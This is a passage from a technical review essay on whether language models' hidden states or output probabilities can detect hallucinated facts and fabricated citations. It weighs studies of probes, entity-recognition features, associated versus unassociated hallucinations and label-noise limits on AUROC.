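The gain is modest, and the probe helped on only five of eleven benchmarks, including TriviaQA. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, it lowered the AUROC by 0.07. The probe also did worse than comparing LLaDA's answer with extra samples, which gave an AUROC of 0.711 with one extra sample and 0.842 with ten. So LLaDA's outputs taken together still held plenty of information about which answers were wrong, even though the confidence in a single answer had lost most of it.

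### What the output layer can and cannot erase

Liang and colleagues blame the output layer, and here their argument goes too far. Stacking the learned token vectors $w_i$ as the rows of a matrix $W$ gives all the raw scores at once from the final hidden state $h$:

$$z = Wh.$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, $h$ has 2,048 entries, and the vocabulary is many times larger. Even the 30,000 tokens that Liang and colleagues assume in deriving their law would give about 15 equations for every unknown. As long as at least 2,048 of the rows are linearly independent, which a trained model will generally satisfy, one can solve for the hidden state:

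$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top z.$$

Turning the scores into probabilities loses only their overall level. The differences survive, because

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h,$$

and with so many tokens these differences are generally enough to recover $h$ as well.

To see where the loss happens, suppose the hidden state has only two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the vocabulary has three tokens, "4", "7" and "9", with raw scores of 0, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

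| | $p(4)$ | $p(7)$ | $p(9)$ | Entropy | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled code | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 bits | −3.9 | −4.6 |
| Invented code | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 bits | −4.6 | −3.9 |

The top token's probability and the entropy are the same in both cases, so neither score can tell them apart. The model will also nearly always write "4" in both. Yet the three probabilities determine both entries of the hidden state, since $h_1 = \log(p(7)/p(4))$ and $h_2 = \log(p(9)/p(4))$. The output layer therefore preserves the difference, which is lost only when someone reduces the distribution to one number or draws a single token from it.

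Models normalise the final hidden state before multiplying it by $W$, which typically discards the vector's overall length, so one can recover only the normalised version from the scores. Computers also round the scores, which may blur directions in the hidden state that affect them very little. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper normalised the final state twice by mistake. The top-scoring token in their calculation matched the model's actual top token only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction, and they had to withdraw one of their conclusions.

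Common software returns the final hidden state already normalised. If Liang and colleagues used that version, anyone with the full list of scores could also compute their margin, apart from rounding error. Their comparison of margin with entropy would then be between a measure that uses 2,048 numbers and a list of memorised facts, and one that is a single number. Similarly, their claim that recalibration can't help holds only for a recalibrator given a single score.

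Some information may disappear before the output layer, though. With their second adapter, Liang and colleagues computed the margin at every layer. Its AUROC for learned against unlearned entities was 1.000 at layers 29 and 30, but only 0.725 at layer 36, the last. *DRIFT* (2026) suggests that final-layer states may already have discarded some of the model's internal confidence signal, because they are close to a choice of token. Liang and colleagues' main experiment, with a different adapter, found excellent separation at the final layer, so the loss doesn't always happen. Where it does, the signal can't be recovered even from the full set of output scores, and a probe on an earlier layer could have a real advantage.

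The third view is easier to defend with this change. The usual confidence scores discard most of what the final hidden state contains, and the last few layers may discard something too, but the output layer loses very little. A developer who has the probability of every token in the vocabulary has nearly the same information as one who has the final hidden state. A user who sees only the text has much less, but can recover some of it by sampling repeatedly.

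One could test whether the model itself loses the difference by training two probes on the same checked references, one on the full output scores and the other on the hidden states of an earlier layer. If the second probe did clearly better on new references, the model would be losing information before the output layer. That information might still be about how familiar an article is rather than whether its DOI is right.

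## Fourth view: hidden states track recall, not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly reveal whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, not whether its answer is true. The invented codes that Liang and colleagues detected cleanly fit this account too, because they belonged to entities the model had never learned. The third and fourth views differ over cases where a model recalls something and still gets the answer wrong.

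### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may answer "Chicago". Chicago appears near Obama's name so often in training text that the model has learned a strong link between them. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination, meaning a wrong answer that relies on something the model learned about the subject. (Their example of a right answer from the same link, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there.)

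An unassociated hallucination does not rely on learned associations with the subject. For example, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland, a plausible city that has little to do with her name.

To study both kinds, the researchers used facts from Wikidata to write 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They gave these to two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The results were similar for both, and the figures here are for LLaMA, which got 3,506 answers right.

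They sorted the wrong answers by experiment. A model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. If $P$ is the distribution with the name available, $Q$ the distribution with it blocked, and $M$ the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

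$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

Suppose only two cities are possible. If blocking the name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.007 bits.

A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for right answers. By this rule, 1,406 of LLaMA's errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The labels split a continuous scale at a fairly strict cut-off, which some right answers also fall below, so the unassociated group must include errors that rely on the name to some extent.

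### From the name to the answer

Earlier research found that models recall a fact in three steps. The early layers gather information about a person at the tokens of the person's name, the middle layers carry it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers select the answer. Cheang and colleagues disturbed each step in turn. This changed the model's predictions about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated hallucinations.

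The final-token hidden states showed the same pattern. By layer 25, the states for right answers pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 would mean identical directions). Associated hallucinations had the same average, but unassociated ones stayed closer together, at about 0.5. When little information about the person reaches the final token, its hidden state presumably stays close to what the prompt's wording produces. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, unassociated hallucinations scored 0.40 against right answers and associated ones scored 0.00.

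Some of this follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. In "The name of the father of [subject] is", only "is" comes after the name, so the name can affect the prediction only through the attention that they blocked. Errors selected because this route hardly matters will tend to respond weakly to disturbing the name itself. The disturbance is therefore not very independent confirmation, though Cheang and colleagues treat it as such. The overlap between associated hallucinations and right answers is more informative. Both rely heavily on the name, but the sorting did not ensure that their final hidden states would look alike.

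Associated hallucinations are also more common for famous people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among those with the most views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated hallucinations rose from about 1% of errors to 29%.

### Detection scores for each kind

The table gives the AUROC of six scores, each tested on how well it separates right answers from one kind of hallucination.

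| Score | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detect unassociated hallucinations very well, but so does every other method, including a page-view count that doesn't involve the model. Most of these hallucinations have low token probability because the model spreads its probability over many possible names. Associated hallucinations have low entropy, like right answers, and the answer's probability doesn't help detect them. The hidden states therefore work best on errors that can already be detected from the output, and much less well on confident errors.

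At a typical threshold, the best probe caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7.5% of right answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. A developer who used it to filter out confident errors would also lose about a third of the model's correct answers and would still miss two in five of the errors.

Even so, hidden states improve on output probability more for associated hallucinations (0.69 against 0.49) than for unassociated ones (0.93 against 0.86). This is a problem for a strict version of the fourth view, and it resembles the gap of 0.75 to 0.54 that Liang and colleagues found among low-entropy answers. But the extra information may not be about truth. Every associated hallucination relies on the name more than the average right answer does, while right answers fall on both sides of that average. A probe could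 therefore score above chance by detecting unusually strong reliance on the name.

Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to refuse. They paired 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations with refusals, and kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged. LLaMA then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So on questions about familiar people, it was no more likely to refuse when it had been wrong than when it had been right. Training on associated hallucinations instead produced refusals on only 33% of new questions of that kind. The training was only one pass with a small adapter, and a longer run might do better.

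### Features for known and unknown names

Why would hidden states carry a recall signal in the first place? Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a likely source using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a few directions $d_j$ chosen out of a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

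Most of the weights $a_j$ are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction a feature, and can often tell what it responds to from the text that activates it.

They asked the Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities. Some features, most clearly in the middle layers, were active almost only on one group, regardless of the type of entity. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

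The researchers then changed the hidden states to see whether these features affect behaviour. They added a multiple of a feature's direction,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j,$$

while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse almost every time. The known-entity feature had a smaller effect in the other direction, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The changes were large, about twice the length of the hidden state itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

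Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that extract facts about it. This fits the weak flow of information that Cheang and colleagues later found in unassociated hallucinations.

### A default refusal and a misattributed paper

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, traced which features promote or suppress others, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

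Their main addition is that refusal appears to be the default. "Can't answer" features activate whenever a user asks the model something, and features for known entities suppress them. No known-entity features activate strongly enough to do this when the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, so it replies that it has no record of him. With Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppress the refusal and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated those features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

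This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

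For Karpathy, several of the known-entity features were active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the known-entity features enough, the model refused to answer. They think the model recognised the name, which switched off the refusal, and then had to name some paper. A famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher. The model worded its wrong answer confidently, but the researchers didn't report its token probabilities.

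The known-entity features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a detector might have picked up some difference between the two. But the model recognizes the name before it chooses a paper, so these features would be about as strong if it had gone on to name a paper that Karpathy did write. They can't by themselves distinguish a true attribution from a false one.

The evidence for this circuit is a handful of case studies. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of their interventions failed. For example, activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Other effects appeared only when the interventions were very strong. They conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

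### Familiar names with wrong facts

Later work supports the distinction between recognising a name and knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the model had written anything, two measures of how widely activity is spread across a layer's neurons separated well-known names from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Neither measure needed labelled examples.

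Recognition was already near its ceiling in the smallest model, but accuracy was not. Under strict marking, the four models answered fully correctly about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 well-known athletes, in order of size. A filter based on familiarity would have passed nearly all of these athletes for the smallest model, and every answer would have contained an error or an omission. (More lenient marking gave 6, 16, 24 and 33.)

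A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the earlier experiments on Gemma beyond English. It reports that some entity features are shared between languages, and that changing them still works where the model's knowledge is wrong. In Arabic, for example, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The features apparently respond to the tower's name whether or not the model associates it with the right city.

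### Short factual questions and misconceptions

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, draw a similar distinction from the geometry of hidden states. They describe a region centred on the average hidden state for uninformative prompts such as "The" or "Hello". A state that falls into this region depends only weakly on the question. The region holds no fact, unlike those in the third view's attractor account, which hold memorised facts.

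They expect short factual questions to show this clearly, because a model that lacks the single right answer falls back to the default state. On common misconceptions, the model instead recalls a wrong answer it learned in training, and the hidden states for true and false answers overlap. These two cases closely match unassociated and associated hallucinations.

The results for small models mostly fit this view. On HaluEval QA, a set of short questions, distance from the centres of the true and false groups gave an AUROC of about 0.98 in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the same four models scored between 0.61 and 0.77.

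In the two largest models tested, the pattern reversed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.57 on the short questions and 0.94 on the misconceptions, and Mistral-7B scored 0.70 and 0.94. These runs used only 1,000 examples each, so the estimates for short questions are quite imprecise, but the reversal means the pattern can't yet be treated as a general rule. Not all tasks with a single right answer separated well, either. On FEVER, a set of claims to mark as true or false, the small models scored between 0.52 and 0.73.

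There are also reasons to doubt the high scores. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, three models scored a perfect 1.000 at layer 1 or layer 3. A model has done very little processing by then, so the wording or length of the text may have been enough to predict the labels. The prompt templates for both MuSiQue and HaluEval QA include an answer, and the labels come from the datasets' annotations. A difference in how the datasets' true and false answers are written could therefore be mistaken for a difference between recall and invention.

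The theory doesn't explain the pattern well either. Its main theorem concerns the ratio of the spread of true states to the spread of false ones:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\text{true}]}{\mathrm{Var}[\text{false}]} \geq C \log(|\mathcal{A}|+1),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of valid answers. With a fixed $C$, this minimum rises with the number of valid answers, so it should be lowest for short factual questions and highest for summaries. The measured ratios for the smallest Llama model ran the other way, at 4.6 and 10 on the two sets of short-answer questions and 1.5 on summaries. The formula can accommodate this only if $C$ falls sharply from one task to the other. *Hallucination Basins* is therefore suggestive support for the fourth view, and the sorting experiment of Cheang and colleagues remains the stronger evidence.

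### Predictions for fabricated identifiers

Cheang and colleagues studied four relations, none of which involves a reference. But their distinction gives different predictions for three common fabrications, depending on what the model has to recall.

| Fabrication | What the model probably recalls | Prediction for the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| A DOI for a paper that doesn't exist | Nothing about the paper | Visible |
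| A false title credited to a real, well-known author | The author and the author's field | Mostly hidden |
| An article number one off from the right one | The law and roughly where the subject belongs | Mostly hidden |

The prediction applies only to the serial number in the invented DOI, because the model may well recall the publisher's prefix and the journal's code.

An exception is a nonexistent paper whose title closely resembles a real one, because the model may then recall the real paper's DOI. That error would be associated, so under this view it would be hard to detect from hidden states. In Linardon and colleagues' study, most of the DOIs on fabricated citations belonged to real but unrelated articles. The model may have recalled some of these DOIs and attached them to the wrong citation, and it may have invented others that happened to be in use.

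The false title is a more general form of the Karpathy case. The author's name strongly affects which title the model produces, and the known-entity features would be active for the author whether the title was right or wrong. But if the model had barely encountered the author, it would have little to recall, and the title should look unassociated.

The near-miss article number is the least certain of the three. If the model recalls roughly where a subject belongs, as Alrajeh's results on the Saudi law suggest, blocking attention to the subject would change the number it gives, and the error would count as associated. But a model with only a rough idea might also divide its probability among several neighbouring numbers, which would visibly raise the entropy even though the stated confidence was not lower. Alrajeh didn't record token probabilities, so we can't tell from her data whether this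 happened.

Researchers could test all three predictions with the same sorting method. They would block attention to the title, the author or the legal subject while the model writes the identifier, measure how much the model's probabilities change, and check each identifier against a registry. If a probe detected false titles by famous authors as well as it detected DOIs for nonexistent papers, that result would count against the fourth view.

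### The case for using a recall signal anyway

People who think hidden states reveal fabricated facts can accept most of this argument. For many fabricated references, the problem is that the model recalled nothing, and a signal that detects this is useful even if it doesn't detect falsehood in general.

The numbers for LLaMA support them. Unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of its errors. If the best probe's results held for the whole set, it would remove about 6,400 of the 8,787 errors, along with about 260 right answers. Even if the probe caught no associated hallucinations, the share of right answers among those that remained would rise from 29% to about 58%. But about 59% of the remaining errors would then be associated ones, so the filtered answers would contain a higher proportion of confident errors than before.

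They can also point to signs that hidden states carry some information about correctness itself. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted, before the model answered, whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. However, the wrong answers in that test involved both familiar and unfamiliar entities, so unfamiliarity may account for much of the score.

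This reply leaves open how much the hidden states add, since the answer's probability alone reached 0.86 on unassociated hallucinations. Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities much less well calibrated, and if separation suffers too, output probability may be a poorer guide in a chatbot than it was in LLaMA-3-8B. But the entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in base Gemma still controlled refusals in the chat version. A recall signal in the hidden states might therefore add more in a post-trained model than in the base models tested, though a fair test would have to compare it with output probability in the same chatbot.

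## Whether probes find fabricated names and citations in generated text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared probes with output scores on long answers from chat models. In text by Llama-3.3-70B, their probes detected fabricated names, dates and references with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the best output score. Probes attached to other models did nearly as well on the same text, so much of what the probes detect seems to be available to any model that reads it. The result therefore supports the third view less strongly than the gap in AUROC alone would suggest.

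### Labels for single names and dates

A long answer usually mixes right and wrong details, so one label for the whole answer doesn't show which details are wrong. For HalluEntity, a 2025 benchmark for detection methods, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues marked each hallucinated entity in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. Obeso and colleagues did the same on a scale large enough to train probes. They wrote or collected roughly 24,000 prompts on science, medicine, law, famous people and other subjects, about 1,000 of which asked for references throughout the answer.

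Claude Sonnet 4, which could search the web, then picked out the people, places, dates, quantities and references in each answer and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. In a random sample of 50 labelled items, five were scholarly references, such as "Bissell & Labarge, 2005" or a journal name with volume and pages. A real name counted as wrong if it was wrong in its context, so the labels cover misattributions, like the paper credited to Karpathy, as well as fabrications.

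The linear probe gives each token $i$ a probability of belonging to a fabricated entity,

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b),$$

where $h_i$ is the token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. This suits facts that go wrong in one place. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be false, and an average over the whole phrase would dilute them. Training follows the same logic, first pushing every token of a fabricated entity towards a high score and later only the highest-scoring one.

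Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA probes, in which the probe is trained together with a small adapter added to the layers below it. The adapter can compute features that the original model never computed, so only the linear probe shows what the original hidden states contain.

### Probes against output scores

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity here is one divided by the probability of the entity's least likely token, and entropy is the highest token entropy within the entity. For semantic entropy, the researchers cut the text just before the entity and sampled ten continuations. HealthBench (medical questions) and MATH (mathematics problems) were not used in training.

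| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| LongFact++ (medicine, law, references, biographies) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

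Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on long answers, where the linear probe scored 0.85 to 0.87 and no output score exceeded 0.76. But on short answers, entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy was slightly ahead of it on MATH. The TriviaQA questions were easier to separate than usual, because the researchers kept only those that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

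Output scores probably do worse on long answers because the text can correctly continue in more ways. After "researchers such as", dozens of names would be correct, so entropy is high even if the model has learned all of them. A trivia question has one answer, so entropy mostly reflects uncertainty about that answer. The weak results in long text are therefore partly due to scores that mix uncertainty about facts with the choice among correct continuations, and they don't show that the output contains no information about factual uncertainty.

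The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while the output scores had no training. In addition, a token's hidden state depends on the token itself, while entropy describes the distribution before the model chose it. It would be fairer to compare the probes with a classifier trained with the same labels on the output probabilities, or on the text alone.

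As an alternative, Obeso and colleagues showed a model a sentence from its own answer and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the model to answer this question raised the AUROC only slightly.

### What the probes catch in practice

The LoRA probe caught 72% of the fabricated entities in Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers when the threshold was set to flag 10% of supported ones. At the same false-positive rate, the linear probe caught 65% and entropy caught 30%. Suppose a service checks 1,000 entities, 100 of them fabricated. The LoRA probe would catch 72 of the fabricated entities and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

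Obeso and colleagues also used a LoRA probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B when any token's score passed 0.5 and replace the answer with an abstention. On SimpleQA, the share of questions the model attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. By these figures, wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, and right answers fell from 21% to just under 10%. They call this trade-off impractical for real use.

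The adapter can also change how the model writes. With the light regularisation used for the scores in the table, a judge model preferred the altered Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty on changes to the output probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

After training as a detector, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes became more cautious, although the probe's labels concerned only which entities were fabricated. In one example, the original model confidently named the wrong referee for a match. The trained model was also wrong, but it added that it couldn't confirm its answer. The researchers saw this change only with light regularisation and with the probe on the last layer. They give only a few examples and don't report how often it happened, so the finding is worth following up but still tentative.

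### How label errors affect the scores

A human checker agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of 50 entities, so the true agreement rate is probably between roughly 71% and 92%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude picked out 729 of these and labelled them all as wrong, but it also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as wrong.

Errors of this kind limit the AUROC that any detector can reach. Let $\pi$ be the true share of fabricated entities and $f$ the share of real ones that the annotator wrongly labels as fabricated. The share of "fabricated" labels that are correct is then

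$$r = \frac{\pi}{\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If the mistakes are random, a detector that ranks every fabricated entity above every real one scores $(1+r)/2$. With $f = 0.158$, that score is 0.87 if 30% of entities are fabricated and 0.93 if half are.

The LoRA probe's scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on Llama-3.3-70B's long answers are suspiciously close to these limits, and above the lower one. Perhaps Claude made fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the planted ones, or the models fabricated very often. Claude's mistakes may also not be random. The instructions told it to be sceptical of obscure claims and to mark any it couldn't confirm as impossible to settle. The researchers then counted those claims as fabricated, so a probe that detected obscurity would get credit for matching the labels even where the obscure detail was true.

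### Probes on another model's text

Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested each on text generated by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on text from the probe's own model. This helps anyone who wants to monitor several models with one detector, but it weakens the third view's interpretation of the results. A probe on Mistral has access only to Llama's text and Mistral's processing of it, so it can't detect information that was in Llama's hidden states but is missing from Llama's output.

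The probe may be responding to wording typical of fabrications, or Mistral may fail to recognise the same obscure facts that Llama failed to recall, since the two learned from similar text. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and every probe did worse on text from larger models, as expected if the model reading the text sometimes lacked facts that the model writing it had learned. Larger models also had larger adapters, which may account for some of their advantage. Failing to recognise a fact is close to the recall signal of the fourth view.

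In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) found something similar with whole claims. Shin (2026) sets out the method in seminar slides of the same title. A helper model breaks a long answer into single claims, an encoder model produces a hidden state for each claim, and a probe predicts from that state whether the claim is true. An automatic fact-checker labels the training claims and is not needed afterwards. The encoder can be the model that wrote the answer or a smaller one.

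Han and colleagues tested detection methods on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their probe needed only one answer, performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, and used up to 100 times less computation. It also worked on text from models outside its training data, using a smaller open model to encode the text. But performing as well as repeated sampling doesn't show that hidden states contain more information about the errors than a set of sampled answers does.

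### Naboulsi's probe on citations

The closest test on scholarly references is Naboulsi's, which used answers from the released version of Tülu 3 8B to the 900 citation questions. Naboulsi had planned to probe the 70-billion-parameter version, but it didn't fit on the available hardware. Even the smaller model fit only with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so the hidden states come from a slightly degraded copy of the model that wrote the answers.

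The data consist of 4,587 citations from these answers, of which the study's automated check labelled 2,363 as fabricated and 2,224 as real. For each citation, Naboulsi gave the model the original prompt and its answer, took the hidden states at layer 14 of 33, and averaged them over the citation's tokens. The probe is a logistic regression on these averages.

Naboulsi first trained a probe for truth in general on 4,026 true and false statements built from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. It scored 0.947 on held-out statements of the same kind but 0.434 on the citations. That second score is no different from chance, although a score below 0.5 could have meant an inverted signal, as with stated confidence in small models. Twenty more probes trained on the same statements with shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the citations, and 30% of them were at least as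 far from 0.5 as the real probe. The choice of layer doesn't explain the result either, because no layer scored above 0.528.

A probe trained on citations did far better, with an AUROC of 0.886. Naboulsi split the citations into halves of 2,294 and 2,293, trained the probe on one half and tested it on the other. No question appeared in both halves, so the probe could not score well by memorising which questions led to fabrication.

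### The difficulty control

Some questions are harder than others, and a probe might detect a hard question without detecting anything about the citation. To test this, Naboulsi needed a measure of difficulty, and took the base model's tendency to offer any citation at all. Llama-3.1-8B had answered each question under four prompts. If $k$ of the four answers contained a citation, the measure was

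$$\log\frac{k + 0.5}{5}.$$

Naboulsi then trained a second probe to predict this measure from the same hidden states and tested whether its predictions also separated fabricated citations from real ones.

| Score | All held-out citations | Obscure works and unanswerable questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on fabrication | 0.886 | 0.895 |
| Probe trained on difficulty | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| The difficulty measure itself | 0.504 | 0.572 |

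The difficulty probe scored 0.504, barely better than chance, and Naboulsi concludes that the fabrication probe detects something other than difficulty. That conclusion is too strong, because a control with almost no connection to fabrication is easy to beat. Base models seldom cite anything, so their tendency to cite depends more on the form of the question than on whether the model could recall a source.

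A better measure was already in the data. On the study's own estimates, a fully trained model has about 2.3 times the odds of fabricating on an unanswerable science question as on one about a well-known work. The type of question therefore does predict fabrication. Leaving out the questions about well-known works didn't lower the probe's score, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the remaining questions still mix obscure works with nonexistent ones. Separate AUROCs for each type would be more convincing. (The code for the control also dates from the day after the 0.886 was known, as Naboulsi points out.)

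### Why the probe doesn't show that the model knows

Naboulsi claims only that a probe can detect a signal correlated with fabrication in the hidden states at the citation, on questions the probe hasn't seen. The study's preregistered plan excluded any claim that the model represents or knows that a citation is fake.

This restraint is justified. A probe's score shows only that something in the hidden states predicts the labels, and the study didn't alter those states to see whether the output changed. If the model represented invented references as false in the same way it represents false statements, the truthfulness probe should have done at least somewhat better than chance on citations.

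The truthfulness probe's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Under the plan registered beforehand, Naboulsi would interpret a score near chance as a failure to transfer between tasks. That interpretation is sensible because a reference isn't a statement. What a probe learned from sentences such as those in a science quiz may not apply to a string of surnames, a year and a journal.

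### Style, topic or fame

Naboulsi's probe scored 0.886, but Naser's classifier scored 0.876 from the text of citations alone. The two studies used different models and labels, so their scores can't be compared directly, but Naser's result shows that a score at this level doesn't require hidden states. Naboulsi's probe averages over the whole citation after the model has written it, so it probably has access to every cue that Naser's classifier used. The study lacks a control in which a text classifier is trained and tested on the same citations. If that classifier also scored 0.88, the hidden states would have added nothing.

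Topic could also account for part of the 0.886 AUROC. US court citations look different from journal references, and the share labelled real varies by field. Among the citations that the databases had not confirmed, across all twelve models in the study, the judge accepted 57% of the legal ones as real, compared with 34% of the scientific and 27% of the medical ones. It often decided on legal citations after one search, which may confirm that a case exists but not its volume and page. Suppose half of a test set is legal citations, of which 57% are real, and 30% of the other half are real. A score based only on whether a citation has the legal format would then have an AUROC of 0.64. That is well below 0.886, so topic can't be the whole explanation.

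Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's accuracy. Even when the data is split by question, a famous paper can appear in both the training and test sets because it can turn up in answers to many different questions. The probe could learn to recognise such papers in training and then classify them correctly in testing. Obeso and colleagues face the same problem with entities. They report that their probes performed about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other types, which counts against the idea that the probes had only learned which types of detail are usually wrong. But within each type, well-known entities are more likely to be real, so the probes could still be relying on fame.

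One could reduce all of these cues at once by comparing real and invented references in the same answer, matched for format and field, with the real ones drawn from little-cited works. A probe that still separated them would be detecting something closer to fabrication.

### DOIs, ISBNs and package names

None of the 50 items sampled from Obeso and colleagues' data is a DOI, an ISBN or a package name. Naboulsi's citations may include DOIs, because one of the prompts asked for a "venue or DOI", but the labels are of little use for testing whether a probe detects invented ones. Under the judge's rules, a reference counted as real if its title, venue and year identified a real paper, even if its DOI didn't work, so a probe trained on these labels learns to pass some references with invented DOIs. Averaging over the whole citation would also dilute a signal that appeared only at the last few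 digits of a DOI, whereas Obeso and colleagues' highest-token score would keep it.

Probes may also not carry over to new kinds of error without fresh training. In an earlier study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find hallucinations in text that was supposed to follow a given source. The probes worked on the kind of data they were trained on, but generalised poorly from one task to another, and from errors that people had edited in to errors that models made themselves. The probes of Obeso and colleagues generalised better, with no drop in performance on the unseen medical questions. But on long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers still scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

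The result on mathematics suggests wider transfer, but solution length may explain part of it. A solution has no entities, so its score was the highest value of any token in it, and a longer solution has more chances to produce a high value. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, length alone would partly separate them from correct ones. Entropy had the same advantage and scored only 0.69 on the larger model, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result. None of the test sets consists of programming requests, so these results don't show whether a probe would catch a package name that a model made up while writing code.

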